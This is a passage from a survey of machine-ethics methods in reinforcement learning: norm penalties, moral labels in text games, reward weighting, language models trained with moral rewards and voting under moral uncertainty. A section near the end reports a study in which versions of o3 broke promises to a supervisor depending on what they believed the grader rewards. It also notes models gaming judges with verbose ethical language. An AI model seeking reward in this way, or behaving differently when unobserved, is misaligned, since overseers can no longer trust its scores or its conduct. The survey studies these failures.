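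Penalties avoid this problem and can express several kinds of norm.

- **Contrary-to-duty obligations:** the pacifist merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if it does not hand over its goods when attacked. It learns to hand them over in the first area and avoid the second.
- **Exceptions:** cutting wood costs 100 points, but a merchant that has no wood gets the 100 points back. It learns to cut wood once.
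- **Deadlines:** a merchant that must reach the market by sunset loses 50 points if it is late. It learns to take a shorter, less profitable route.

The researchers set these penalties by trial and error, and the penalties do not measure how bad each violation is. The penalty for fighting bandits is 24 times the penalty for entering a dangerous area, although staying out is the pacifist's primary duty. The gap exists because the merchant is more tempted to fight than to enter a dangerous area. It loses a lot by handing over its goods, so only a large penalty will make it do that instead of fighting. A merchant that enters a dangerous area already has to lose either its goods or 120 points, so a small extra penalty is probably enough to keep it out. If the price of ore doubled, the penalty for fighting might have to rise too, though fighting would be no worse than before.

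### Deep learning and conflicting norms

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan published a way to calculate the penalties that enforce a given lexicographic ordering of norms. According to Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for only two norms in a small environment. Their alternative, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), combines restraining bolts with neural networks, which can handle far more situations than a table can, and searches for penalties that work.

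They also abandon the strict ordering, under which a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage. Their replacement scores a trained policy by

$$\zeta=\frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible score}}+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)} f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the policy never violates norm $i$ and 0 if it violates the norm as often as possible. $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The researchers set $b=10$, so cutting violations of one norm by 1 percentage point is worth as much as cutting violations of a norm one rank lower by 10 points. A larger $b$ brings the measure closer to a strict ordering.

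This is a better candidate for a detriment measure than the penalties, because the designer states how much each norm matters and the search finds penalties that achieve it. The search tried 100 sets of penalties for each set of norms. For each set of penalties, the researchers trained five policies and scored them with $\zeta$.

The test environment was a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets. An added "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This norm conflicts with the ban on eating ghosts and takes priority over it. The best way to satisfy both is to eat exactly one ghost. A further norm requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating. These are the results for PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, averaged over 20 newly trained policies that played 10,000 games each.

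| Norms | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Failures to stop per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one by the deadline | 4% | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| The same, and stop after eating | 3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

Pac-Man handled both the conflict and the contrary-to-duty obligation. It usually ate one ghost, and it almost always stopped afterwards.

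The penalties did not work well with another learning method. The researchers reused those from the third row with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action. This agent missed the deadline in 41% of games, won only 18%, and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. Because the norm sets the deadline in points, an agent can avoid both penalties by playing badly. The researchers do not say whether the agent had learned to do this or just kept losing early.

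The search can also miss better penalties. With the hungry norm and a ban that applied only to eating orange ghosts, the deep Q-network missed the deadline in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. An alternative set of penalties was clearly better by the researchers' measure, reducing these figures to 8% and 0.05 with about the same share of games won.

Neufeld and colleagues compare their restraining-bolt results with the published figures for two other methods, both of which need an abstract model of the environment. Under the ban on all ghosts, the restraining-bolt agents committed 0.005 or 0.009 violations per game, depending on the learning method, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the other two methods. Under the ban on orange ghosts alone, the figures were 0.024 and 0.053, compared with 0.03 and 0.05, so restraining bolts had no clear advantage. The restraining-bolt agents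 also had more training.

Agents that learned from images of the game obeyed the simple bans, but training failed when the norms conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the delay between the decision not to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points. Even the agents that learned from images did not have to recognise violations, because a separate function reported events to the automata, such as Pac-Man eating a blue ghost. This information is easy to supply in a computer game. On a real street, a program would have to recognise such events from sensor data, and its mistakes would lead it to punish permitted actions and overlook violations.

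## Penalties for immoral acts as a training signal

The Pac-Man agents in the Vienna experiments received a reliable report of every violation. Without such reports, a designer can train a second model to recognise immoral acts and penalise the agent for any act that model flags. Researchers first tried this on a large scale with text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens next.

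### Text games with moral labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, added moral labels to 25 of these games. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every line where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree, from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act gets a label if at least one of five traditions, among them law, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, treats it as significant. Labelling an act bad means only that something about it is bad, which other considerations might outweigh.

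The games' points are a poor guide to whether an action is moral. When experts play the games through, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral, and one game penalizes torture no more than ruffling leaves.

An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of its bad acts towards others. Adding the degrees treats them as amounts, although they only rank the acts. Two thefts of degree 2 therefore score 4, which is more than the 3 for a murder.

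The agent learns $Q(c,a)$, the total reward it can expect from action $a$ in situation $c$. Hendrycks and colleagues give it an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, which estimates how immoral each action is. The agent then chooses by

$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a)>\tau],$$

where $f(a)$ is the estimate, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ is 10, enough to rule out nearly any flagged action. The degrees play no part in this. Murder and theft both lose 10, and if the conscience flags every option, the agent takes the most profitable one.

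| Player | Immorality | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Agent trained on points alone | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Agent with artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Agent with the true labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduces immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table.) Penalties based on the true labels work far better, so the weakness is in recognising immoral acts. The conscience classifies only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly, and its input includes the action but not the situation. The agents also earn less than 4% of the available points. The expert's immorality score of 14.12 suggests that finishing the games takes a good deal of wrongdoing, and these agents hardly got far enough to encounter those choices.

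Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an ordinary training penalty, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act. Even with the true labels, immorality fell only to 1.26. They conclude that changing the agent's choices works better than changing its reward, but a penalty of 0.5 is much milder than one of 10, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the penalty's size. They note that changing the reward has the advantage that the reward can reflect what an action led to.

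Another version of the conscience estimates how pleasant a situation is and flags actions with low estimates. Overall immorality is higher with this version (2.44 against 1.90), but immorality from acts of degree 3 is about a quarter lower. Which version is better therefore depends on how heavily serious acts such as murder are weighted relative to lesser ones such as theft.

Labels in source code also do not account for how the game world has changed by the time the agent acts, as *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) points out. Crowdworkers who read 210 labelled situations in context found 81% of them morally significant.

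MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, has largely replaced Jiminy Cricket. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and separate labels for deception, killing, stealing, power-seeking and other kinds of misconduct. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten of the games to compare a conscience that operates during training with one that steers an already trained agent.

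| Agent | Violations (random agent = 100) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained on points alone | 162 | 29.7 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 106 | 27.7 |
| Steered after training, conscience has half the say | 100 | 15.6 |
| Steered after training, conscience decides alone | 95 | 11.9 |

On these totals, training with a conscience works better than steering. It removes about a third of the violations and loses 7% of the points, whereas the fully steered agent earns no more points than a random one. Mujtaba and colleagues nevertheless prefer steering, which needs no retraining and lets a designer choose which kind of misconduct to discourage. Steering looks better when judged on a single kind of misconduct. Its totals average over agents that each avoid one kind, and the agent steered away from killing cut its killings from 162 to 50 on the same scale.

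### How heavy the penalty must be

A penalty that is too small only sets a price for wrongdoing. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate a weight that is large enough. They give the agent three rewards:

- $R_0$ for its own goal
- $R_N$, zero or negative, for breaking norms
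- $R_E$, zero or positive, for praiseworthy acts.

Let $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$ be the expected discounted totals of these rewards under a policy. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher $V_N$ and none has a higher $V_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest $V_0$ of all ethical policies. The problem is to find a weight $w$ such that every policy that maximises

$$V_0+w\,(V_N+V_E)$$

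is ethical-optimal.

They prove that such a weight exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy is available. Every unethical policy has a lower $V_N+V_E$ than the ethical ones. Raising $w$ multiplies this shortfall until it outweighs whatever the policy gains in $V_0$. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so some weight is large enough to do this for every unethical one.

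Their algorithm finds the smallest such weight by computing the policies that would be best for some positive $w$ and comparing the two with the highest ethical value. In their example, garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each earlier step. It also earns 10 ethical points for pushing the garbage into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at another agent. There are three candidate policies.

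| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N+V_E$ | Total, $w=0.4$ | Total, $w=0.6$ | Total, $w=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get rid of the garbage regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −5.0 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Respect the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Behave fully civilly | 0.59 | 2.4 | 1.55 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

The civil policy overtakes the second policy when $w$ exceeds $(1.43-0.59)/(2.4-1.2)=0.7$. With a weight of 0.71, the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin.

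The guarantee is for optimal policies. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that it applies to a trained agent only once the agent's policy is close enough to the optimal one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, but this leaves very little room for error. At a weight of 0.71, the civil policy scores only 0.012 points more than the second-best policy, so a slightly imperfect learner could settle on the second-best one. At a weight of 2, the difference would be 1.56 points.

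The guarantee holds only if an ethical policy exists, which is not always the case. If the only way to the bin led through the other agent, no policy would be best at both avoiding violations and doing praiseworthy things, so the guarantee would not apply. It still applies when every policy breaks some norm, because an ethical policy's total penalty has to be only the smallest available, which need not be zero. In such a dilemma, the agent learns to choose the lesser evil, as measured by the penalties.

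Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take those penalties as given. If the designer had set the penalty for hitting the other agent at 1 instead of 10, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee that the agent maximises the wrong quantity. They have since extended the approach to several values, and Knoks and Slavkovik note that one of these, the "value of achievement", stands for the agent's own objective.

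### Where the numbers come from

Programmers usually set moral rewards by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves as intended. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, propose taking these values from models that specialists already use. They tested this on a simulated drone that flies across a 20 by 20 grid to carry out one of three tasks.

- **Disaster relief:** the drone should fly over the places most in need of aid. Published formulas predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's size, population and GDP, and the reward multiplies the three predictions together.
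- **Wildlife:** the drone should avoid disturbing animals. The penalty comes from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of how populations of predators and prey affect each other.
- **Cardiac arrest:** the drone carries a defibrillator. The reward follows a formula for the patient's chance of survival after $t$ minutes, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$, which is about 55% after one minute and 21% after five.

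For each task they built five grids and compared one modelled reward with five handwritten ones on each, for 90 experiments in total. In the wildlife task, drones trained with the modelled reward disturbed no animals on any grid, while those trained with handwritten penalties often scared animals away. In the disaster task, agents trained with the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average for handwritten rewards on four of the five grids, though the best handwritten reward sometimes did better. In the cardiac task, the modelled reward only equalled the best handwritten one, which simply subtracted a point per step.

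Results from the handwritten rewards varied widely with the numbers chosen, which supports the complaint about setting rewards by hand. But the comparison is biased towards the modelled rewards, because Rigley and colleagues judged the drones by much the same quantities that the models calculate. The handwritten rewards also all came from one programmer.

People still have to make moral choices when they use a model. Predicted damage costs rise steeply with GDP, so multiplying by them can send aid to a rich area before an equally populous poor one. The formulas do not determine how important each of the three predictions should be, so Rigley and colleagues had to decide, and they chose to give them equal importance.

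### Ranked norms as a cost

MoralityGym's small trolley worlds make the ranking of norms explicit. Rosen and colleagues define a norm by four things: a label for a pattern of conduct, a function $\rho(\pi)$ from 0 to 1 for how far policy $\pi$ shows that pattern, a whole number for the norm's force, and whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the pattern. The policy's score on the norm is

$$M(\pi)=\begin{cases}\rho(\pi) & \text{if the norm prescribes the pattern}\\ 1-\rho(\pi) & \text{if it prohibits the pattern.}\end{cases}$$

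A Morality Chain lists $k$ norms from the strongest to the weakest, without ties. The overall score is the weighted average described earlier, which in symbols is

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i M_i(\pi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},\qquad w_k=1,\qquad w_{i-1}=\frac{1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j}{\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the smallest significant difference. The weights grow very fast as the chain gets longer. With $\beta=0.01$, the top norm has a weight of 20,200 in a chain of three norms and about two million in a chain of four.

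Rosen and colleagues turn the same chain into a penalty for training. The first time an agent breaks a norm about an action or event in an episode, it receives a penalty equal to the norm's full weight. Breaking that norm again in the same episode adds nothing. For norms about amounts of harm, the penalty is proportional to the harm, so if three of a possible five people die, the agent receives three-fifths of the weight. An agent that has already pushed one person can therefore push another without further penalty under the norm against pushing, and only a norm about the amount of harm would add a penalty for the second push.

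They tried four chains. The utility chain minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. The dual-process chain puts avoiding direct, personal harm ahead of minimising total harm. The other two add a norm against harm to the agent itself. Four learning agents and a random one took part:

- PPO, trained on the task reward alone
- PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of the moral cost during training to keep the cost below a limit
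- CPO, which also enforces a limit but restricts each change to the policy
- shaped PPO, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward.

These are some of the scores.

| World and chain | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever, utility | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Lever or push, utility | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
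| Standard push, dual-process | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Lever, push or self-sacrifice, dual-process with agent harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

Shaped PPO came first in all 14 combinations of world and chain that Rosen and colleagues report. PPO scored below the random agent in 12 of them, and PPO-Lagrangian did so in 13. Other people's deaths don't affect the task reward, so PPO's failure is unsurprising. The failure of PPO-Lagrangian is more worrying, because that method is designed to limit penalties.

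The random agent's 0.955 in the last row shows that a high score can mean little. That chain puts the most weight on not harming anyone personally, and an agent that wanders at random will rarely harm anyone that way.

CPO and shaped PPO did best on the highest norms, often by sacrificing lower ones. The weights may partly explain this, because in a chain of four norms the lowest contributes less than a millionth of the total possible penalty and so hardly affects learning. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two norms have equal force.

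### Language models with moral rewards

Language models already know a great deal about what people consider wrong, so training can reward them for acting on it. Tennant and colleagues trained models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Their reward is

$$R=R_{\text{game}}+\alpha R_{\text{action}},$$

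where the second term scores the morality of the move. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, repeated this with larger models, with $\alpha=0.5$. A variant replaced the score for the move with one for the reasoning behind it, from another language model acting as judge.

Singh tested the models on 200 yes-or-no questions of moral judgment and on 30 short stories with four choices each. The stories give a misconduct score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The results below are for the 27-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

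| Training | Judgment, 27B | Misconduct, 27B | Judgment, 9B | Misconduct, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 | 81.0% | 0.050 |
| Game reward only | 77.5% | 0.046 | 81.0% | 0.083 |
| Moral reward for actions | 66.5% | 0.035 | 83.0% | 0.072 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 83.5% | 0.067 |

Moral rewards slightly improved the larger model's choices but made its judgments considerably worse, with 23 more wrong answers out of 200. The smaller model judged slightly better after moral training but chose slightly worse than it did with no training. The differences in misconduct were small, and the test had only 30 stories. The clearer benefit was that the larger model became less likely to abandon ethical conduct when assigned an immoral persona.

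With a model of 2 billion parameters, the judge gave everything nearly the same score. Singh concludes that such a reward teaches a model to use moral language without changing what it does.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) uses 680 moral scenarios rather than games, and each scenario has two possible actions. An and Du rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for choosing the action that a given moral theory favours and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On scenarios held back from training, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology.

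The model therefore learned something that carries over to new cases, but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. The score compares three theories on a scale with an adjustable "temperature", and lower temperatures magnify small differences. At a temperature of 1, no gain could exceed about 0.42, so An and Du must have used a lower one. A language model decided which action each theory favours. Its labels mark an action only as aligned or opposed, so a model trained on them does not learn which of two opposed actions is worse.

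According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies found that moral training encourages cooperation but may leave models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Its effects may also not last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that first learned rules of good character and were then rewarded for breaking one of them. The earlier training slowed the harmful learning but did not prevent it.

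### Learning the score instead of the morality

A learner rewarded for its score may find ways to raise it that have little to do with morality. In a simple environment it exploits gaps in the scoring, as the merchant in the Vienna experiments could collect rewards for compliance by dawdling. A language model can exploit the judge. According to Singh, it can raise its score by writing at length, naming ethical theories, or drifting towards the judge's moral opinions, without choosing better actions.

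A capable model may aim at whatever it expects its grader (the automated process that scores it) to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty.

To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants tasks finished at any cost. Each copy then faces a coding task that it can complete only by breaking an explicit promise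 to a supervisor. The models are versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning.

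This is a serious problem for any detriment measure that designers use for both training and testing. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader gets the highest score, so training does not push it to change and testing does not reveal that it is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues expect such models to behave worse when nobody is grading or the grader makes mistakes.

Defenders of moral rewards can point out that the run trained o3 for capability, without safety training, and that the tests mostly concern coding. The experiment does not rule out that a model given moral rewards throughout training might have come to care about honesty itself. But a model that only sought reward would also do well under moral rewards, so doing well in training would not show that a model cares about honesty.

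The 9% also supports a more modest defence, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An accurate moral score can therefore lead even a reward-seeking model to behave well, if the model expects the score to apply. This makes the score's accuracy more important, but it offers little reassurance about how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

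Reward-seeking also requires some representation of the grader. The agents in MoralityGym's grid worlds observe only positions, levers and trolleys, so the objection about reward-seeking doesn't apply to their good scores, though the simpler objection about gaps in the measure does.

### Whether a moral benchmark is possible

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark assumes that there are moral facts and that its designers know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that all such claims are false.

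In their view, dilemmas make things worse. Philosophers devised the trolley problem to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so it has no right answer by design, and a machine cannot pass or fail it. The Moral Machine experiment collected people's opinions on whom a driverless car should spare, but what people say they would do does not establish what a car ought to do.

Someone who denies that moral facts exist might reply that human opinion is then the best standard available. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants this but calls it irrelevant to its objection, which is that researchers measure a sociological fact, how acceptable people find a decision, and present the result as a measure of ethics.

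The argument from metaethics does not prove that a moral benchmark is impossible. If the existence of moral facts is in dispute, designers may not simply assume them, but it does not follow that there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore also argue that, even if moral facts exist, no set of test cases covers the endless rare situations in the real world. That is a good reason to doubt that a high score predicts conduct outside the test, but it applies equally to tests of driving or medical diagnosis, which still measure something.

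Many uses of a detriment measure need much less than a complete moral theory. Nobody has to settle metaethics to object to a game that gives the same penalty for torture as for ruffling leaves. Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly modest about their labels, which they present as a first look at agents' behaviour rather than as fixed moral truths. They strongly discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

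LaCroix and Luccioni prefer that researchers talk about values, because they must then state which values a system follows and whose they are. MoralityGym's scores come close to this, since each is relative to a named chain. A score of 0.935 on the utility chain measures how well an agent protected humans first, animals second and robots third, and someone who rejects that order can still accept the measurement.

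*Position* (2026) calls for the same thing on a larger scale. It argues that results are hard to compare because each benchmark constructs its own set of norms, and it proposes shared datasets, built with expert help, of the principles each moral theory endorses and how they apply. If Kantians agreed on the answers, researchers could use such a dataset to test whether an agent reasons as a Kantian should, though this would not settle whether the agent should follow Kantian ethics.

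## Ranking actions when moral theories disagree

A score on one of MoralityGym's chains measures an agent against a single moral theory. Designers who don't know which theory is right face moral uncertainty and may want the agent to take several into account. They can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, with the credences adding up to 1. A credence can also represent the share of people who hold a theory.

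The simplest way to combine theories is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how good an action is according to one theory. For each action, the agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. This makes sense only if the theories' scores are in the same units.

### How a change of units reverses the ranking

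Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the trolley case. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while their deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. They also try a "boosted" deontology, which multiplies every deontological score by 10. With five people in danger and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are as follows.

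| | Credence | Turn the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total with ordinary deontology** | | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Boosted deontology | 0.4 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total with boosted deontology** | | −4.6 | −3.0 |

Boosting deontology reverses the choice, although the original and boosted versions rank all options and gambles identically. The credence in utilitarianism needed to justify turning the trolley rises from 20% to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman see no fact that could settle which version is correct, because there is no known way to convert between people harmed and units of wrongful causing. They allow that a common scale may exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could try to infer it from experts' judgments.

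### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose instead that each theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of its scores. They offer two voting methods that follow this principle, the first of which is Nash voting.

1. Each theory starts an episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At each step, a separate program for each theory casts votes of any size for or against each action.
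3. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The agent deducts the votes from each theory's budget. If a program tries to overspend, the agent scales its votes down to what is left.

Each program learns by trial and error to get as much choiceworthiness for its theory as it can. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own voting.

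The second method, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics because it calculates the votes from the theories' scores. In state $s$, the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

- $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$.
- $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total choiceworthiness that theory $i$ can expect after action $a$.
- $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i$ over the available actions.
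- $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of $Q_i$ between actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies $\sigma_i$ by 10, so boosting deontology has no effect.

$Q_i$ must account for the other theories' influence on later moves. In one test, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a large man in front of the trolley. A standard learning method calculated the utilitarian estimate as if utilitarianism would also control the next move, so the agent often lied and then did not push, which was bad under both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman prevented this by basing the estimates on what the combined agent would do next.

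### What each method chose

They trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, with between 1 and 10 people in danger.

| Problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto one person, or do nothing | Follows the theory with the higher credence, however many people are in danger | Turns the trolley more often as more people are in danger |
| Turn it onto two people, push a large man, or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing | Turns the trolley if the credences are similar |
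| The first problem with an added "doomsday" option that both theories rank last | Ignores the extra option | Does nothing in many cases where it would otherwise turn the trolley |

The stakes don't affect the result of Nash voting in the first problem because a program that can influence only one decision gains nothing by saving votes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, with an unknown number of people in danger from the second, the programs sometimes saved votes, and the stakes then affected the result.

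In the second problem, turning the trolley is a compromise between utilitarianism and deontology. Under utilitarianism, pushing scores −1, turning scores −2, and doing nothing scores minus the number of people in danger. Under deontology, the same actions score −4, −1 and 0. Turning is neither theory's first choice, so it gets no votes under Nash voting.

Variance voting finds the compromise but is vulnerable to the doomsday option, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Adding it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on every other option. If each problem is simplified to a single choice, turning the trolley requires the following credence in utilitarianism.

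| People in danger | Without the doomsday option | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

A designer could remove any option that every theory rejects, but would have to restore the doomsday option if a third theory, even one with a tiny credence, favoured it.

Variance voting also measures stakes only relative to the agent's other dilemmas. The first column varies because the agent meets trolleys that threaten anywhere from 1 to 10 people. If every trolley threatened the same number of people, whether five or five million, each theory would cast a vote of 1 for its preferred action and −1 for the other, and the theory with the higher credence would always win.

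Some such defect is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method without chance can have both of the following properties unless one voter dictates every result. The first, called the Pareto property, is that the method never picks an option when every voter prefers another. The second is that adding an option that does not win never changes which of the others wins. Variance voting has only the first property. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has only the second, but they have not proved it.

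Picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences, avoids Arrow's theorem but is dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% ranks shutting down the internet forever as the best action, an agent that picks a theory at random at every step will eventually shut it down.

The experiments illustrate these properties but are too small to show how often they would matter. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once. Nash voting often failed to settle on stable behaviour, and in those cases they chose the most representative result by eye.

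### When one theory's scores are extreme

Even if theories share a scale, one with extreme scores can dominate the total. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot with time to deal with only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room. The left-hand room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are inside. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left-hand room, where the robot would save two people on average. Its deontological theory favours the person who is clearly in danger.

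| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| **Total** | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of deontology, a theory in which its designers have almost no confidence. With these scores, deontology determines the robot's choice whenever the designers' credence in it is above about 0.011%. If a theory contained an absolute prohibition, any credence above zero would be decisive, just as any chance of a level 1 breach is decisive in Sweeney's calculator without a cut-off.

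Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical when a theory with very little credence can dominate the decision because its scores are large enough. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the most extreme sense, because this can happen however small the credence is. They propose two replacements from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

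The first is a trimmed average. For each action, the robot discards the lowest and highest scores, up to a set share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. If that share is 10%, deontology's score is discarded and the robot goes left. A theory with a credence above 10% could still dominate. The other replacement ranks actions by their credence-weighted median score. It is never fanatical, but any theory with a credence above 50% determines the ranking by itself. A 51% credence that an act is mildly good would outweigh a 49% credence that it is an atrocity. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean towards moderate trimming.

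Variance voting would also send the robot left, but Szabo and colleagues object to rescaling the scores. In their view, a theory that forbids torture whatever the consequences implies that more is at stake, so a designer who shrinks its scores misrepresents it. Ecoffet and Lehman treat the size of a theory's scores as an arbitrary result of the units used. Designers have to decide which view is right before they can tell whether a huge score reflects high stakes or only the choice of units.

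### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credences should also change with the circumstances. A robot with little time or computing power predicts consequences badly, so it should rely less on utilitarianism. It should rely less on rules in unforeseen situations, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned.

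In Szabo and Modgil's example, a robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country can save either scarce insulin in the left-hand room or a patient in the right-hand one. Saving the insulin would save more lives only if the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot reliably predict. Szabo and Modgil start with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left-hand room only, they multiply the utilitarian credence by a reliability factor of 0.1, then rescale the resulting 0.06 and 0.4 to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. The robot saves the patient, but it would also have done so with the original credences, which give 1.2 for the patient and 0.6 for the insulin under the scores they assume.

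Using different credences for different actions can make the robot reject an option that every theory prefers. Now suppose both theories are forms of utilitarianism. One calculates everything, while the other follows rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't. Only its rule to save the patient is reliable.

| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
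|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating theory | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Theory with rules | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Total** | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin. Szabo and Modgil consider this result acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better than another in every category but worse overall because the categories have different weights.

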